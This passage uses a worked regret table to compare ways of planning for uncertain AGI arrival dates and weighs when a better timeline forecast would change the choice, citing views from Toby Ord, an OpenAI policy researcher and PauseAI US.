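| Plan | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years | AGI in 300 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Slow institution-building | 10 | 80 | 10 | 50 |
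| Half of each | 40 | 65 | 5 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Doing half of each is never the best plan, but it always scores within 20 points of the best. Waiting is best only if AGI is centuries away, and does badly otherwise. A planner can see this without assigning a probability to any of the dates.

The method still requires judgement about likelihood, because deciding that a scenario is credible enough to include is a rough forecast. If she leaves the ten-year scenario off her list, slow institution-building has the smallest maximum regret, at 10. The choice of rule can also change the answer. By the worst-case rule discussed under imprecise probability, slow institution-building is the best plan here because its lowest score, 10, is higher than any other plan's.

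Choosing a robust plan can also lower the expected score. Someone who gives the three dates probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% expects 31 from slow institution-building and only 26.5 from half of each. Ord objects to choosing plans by anticipated regret for a related reason. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks people avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AGI arrived first, though feeling foolish doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Regret in the table is calculated from results instead of feelings, but it also doesn't account for how likely each result is.

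Planners can also build later decisions into a plan. London's long-term flood plan sets out possible sequences of defences for the Thames, and officials monitor sea level and other indicators so that they can start each stage early enough to finish it in time. An AI plan could similarly tie new safeguards to measured abilities instead of dates. The comparison is imperfect because AI abilities have no agreed measure like the one for sea level.

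### When a better forecast is worth having

A forecast helps with a decision only if it could change the choice. In the last example, knowing the date for certain would let the planner pick the best plan every time, raising her expected score from 31 to 42. Most real forecasts would help far less. If new evidence raised the probability of the ten-year scenario from 10% to 15% and lowered that of the 300-year scenario by the same amount, she would still choose slow institution-building. She would switch to an even split between the two plans only once the probability of the ten-year scenario passed about 23%.

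An OpenAI policy researcher made a broader version of this argument in 2022. The researcher said that surveys and reports had already shown AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that more of them would probably not persuade people who still disagreed. Colleagues at OpenAI had expected big improvements in language and image generation between 2020 and 2022, but this did not help them prepare very much. They still had to study each system's risks once it existed. Assessing risks, improving cooperation between developers and bringing capable people into government were examples of work that seemed worth doing on almost any timeline.

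The researcher accepted that choices would differ between extremes such as one year and 100 years. The two ranges differ by roughly that much, so the argument is compatible with research that could show which range is right. It counts mainly against trying to decide between dates as close as 2033 and 2036.

Expensive projects are an exception. A commenter pointed out that doubling the chance of AGI within ten years can double the amount worth spending on a measure that helps only in that period. Forecasts also affect work outside AI. A technology that would take thirty years to have an effect, and that AGI would make unnecessary, loses more than half its value for someone whose median forecast for AGI is twenty years away. The researcher agreed that spending on this scale could be a prominent counterexample.

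The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, complains that people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 for worse ones that finish sooner. The leader says they forget that a project can do good before it peaks and that AGI may come after their median date, and recommends demands that make sense on any timeline, such as a pause. But a pause has drawbacks that would be hard to justify to someone confident that AGI was centuries away, so even the decision to support one depends on a rough forecast.

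One writer on timelines replied that nobody should change plans from month to month, but that the evidence shifted enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider theirs.
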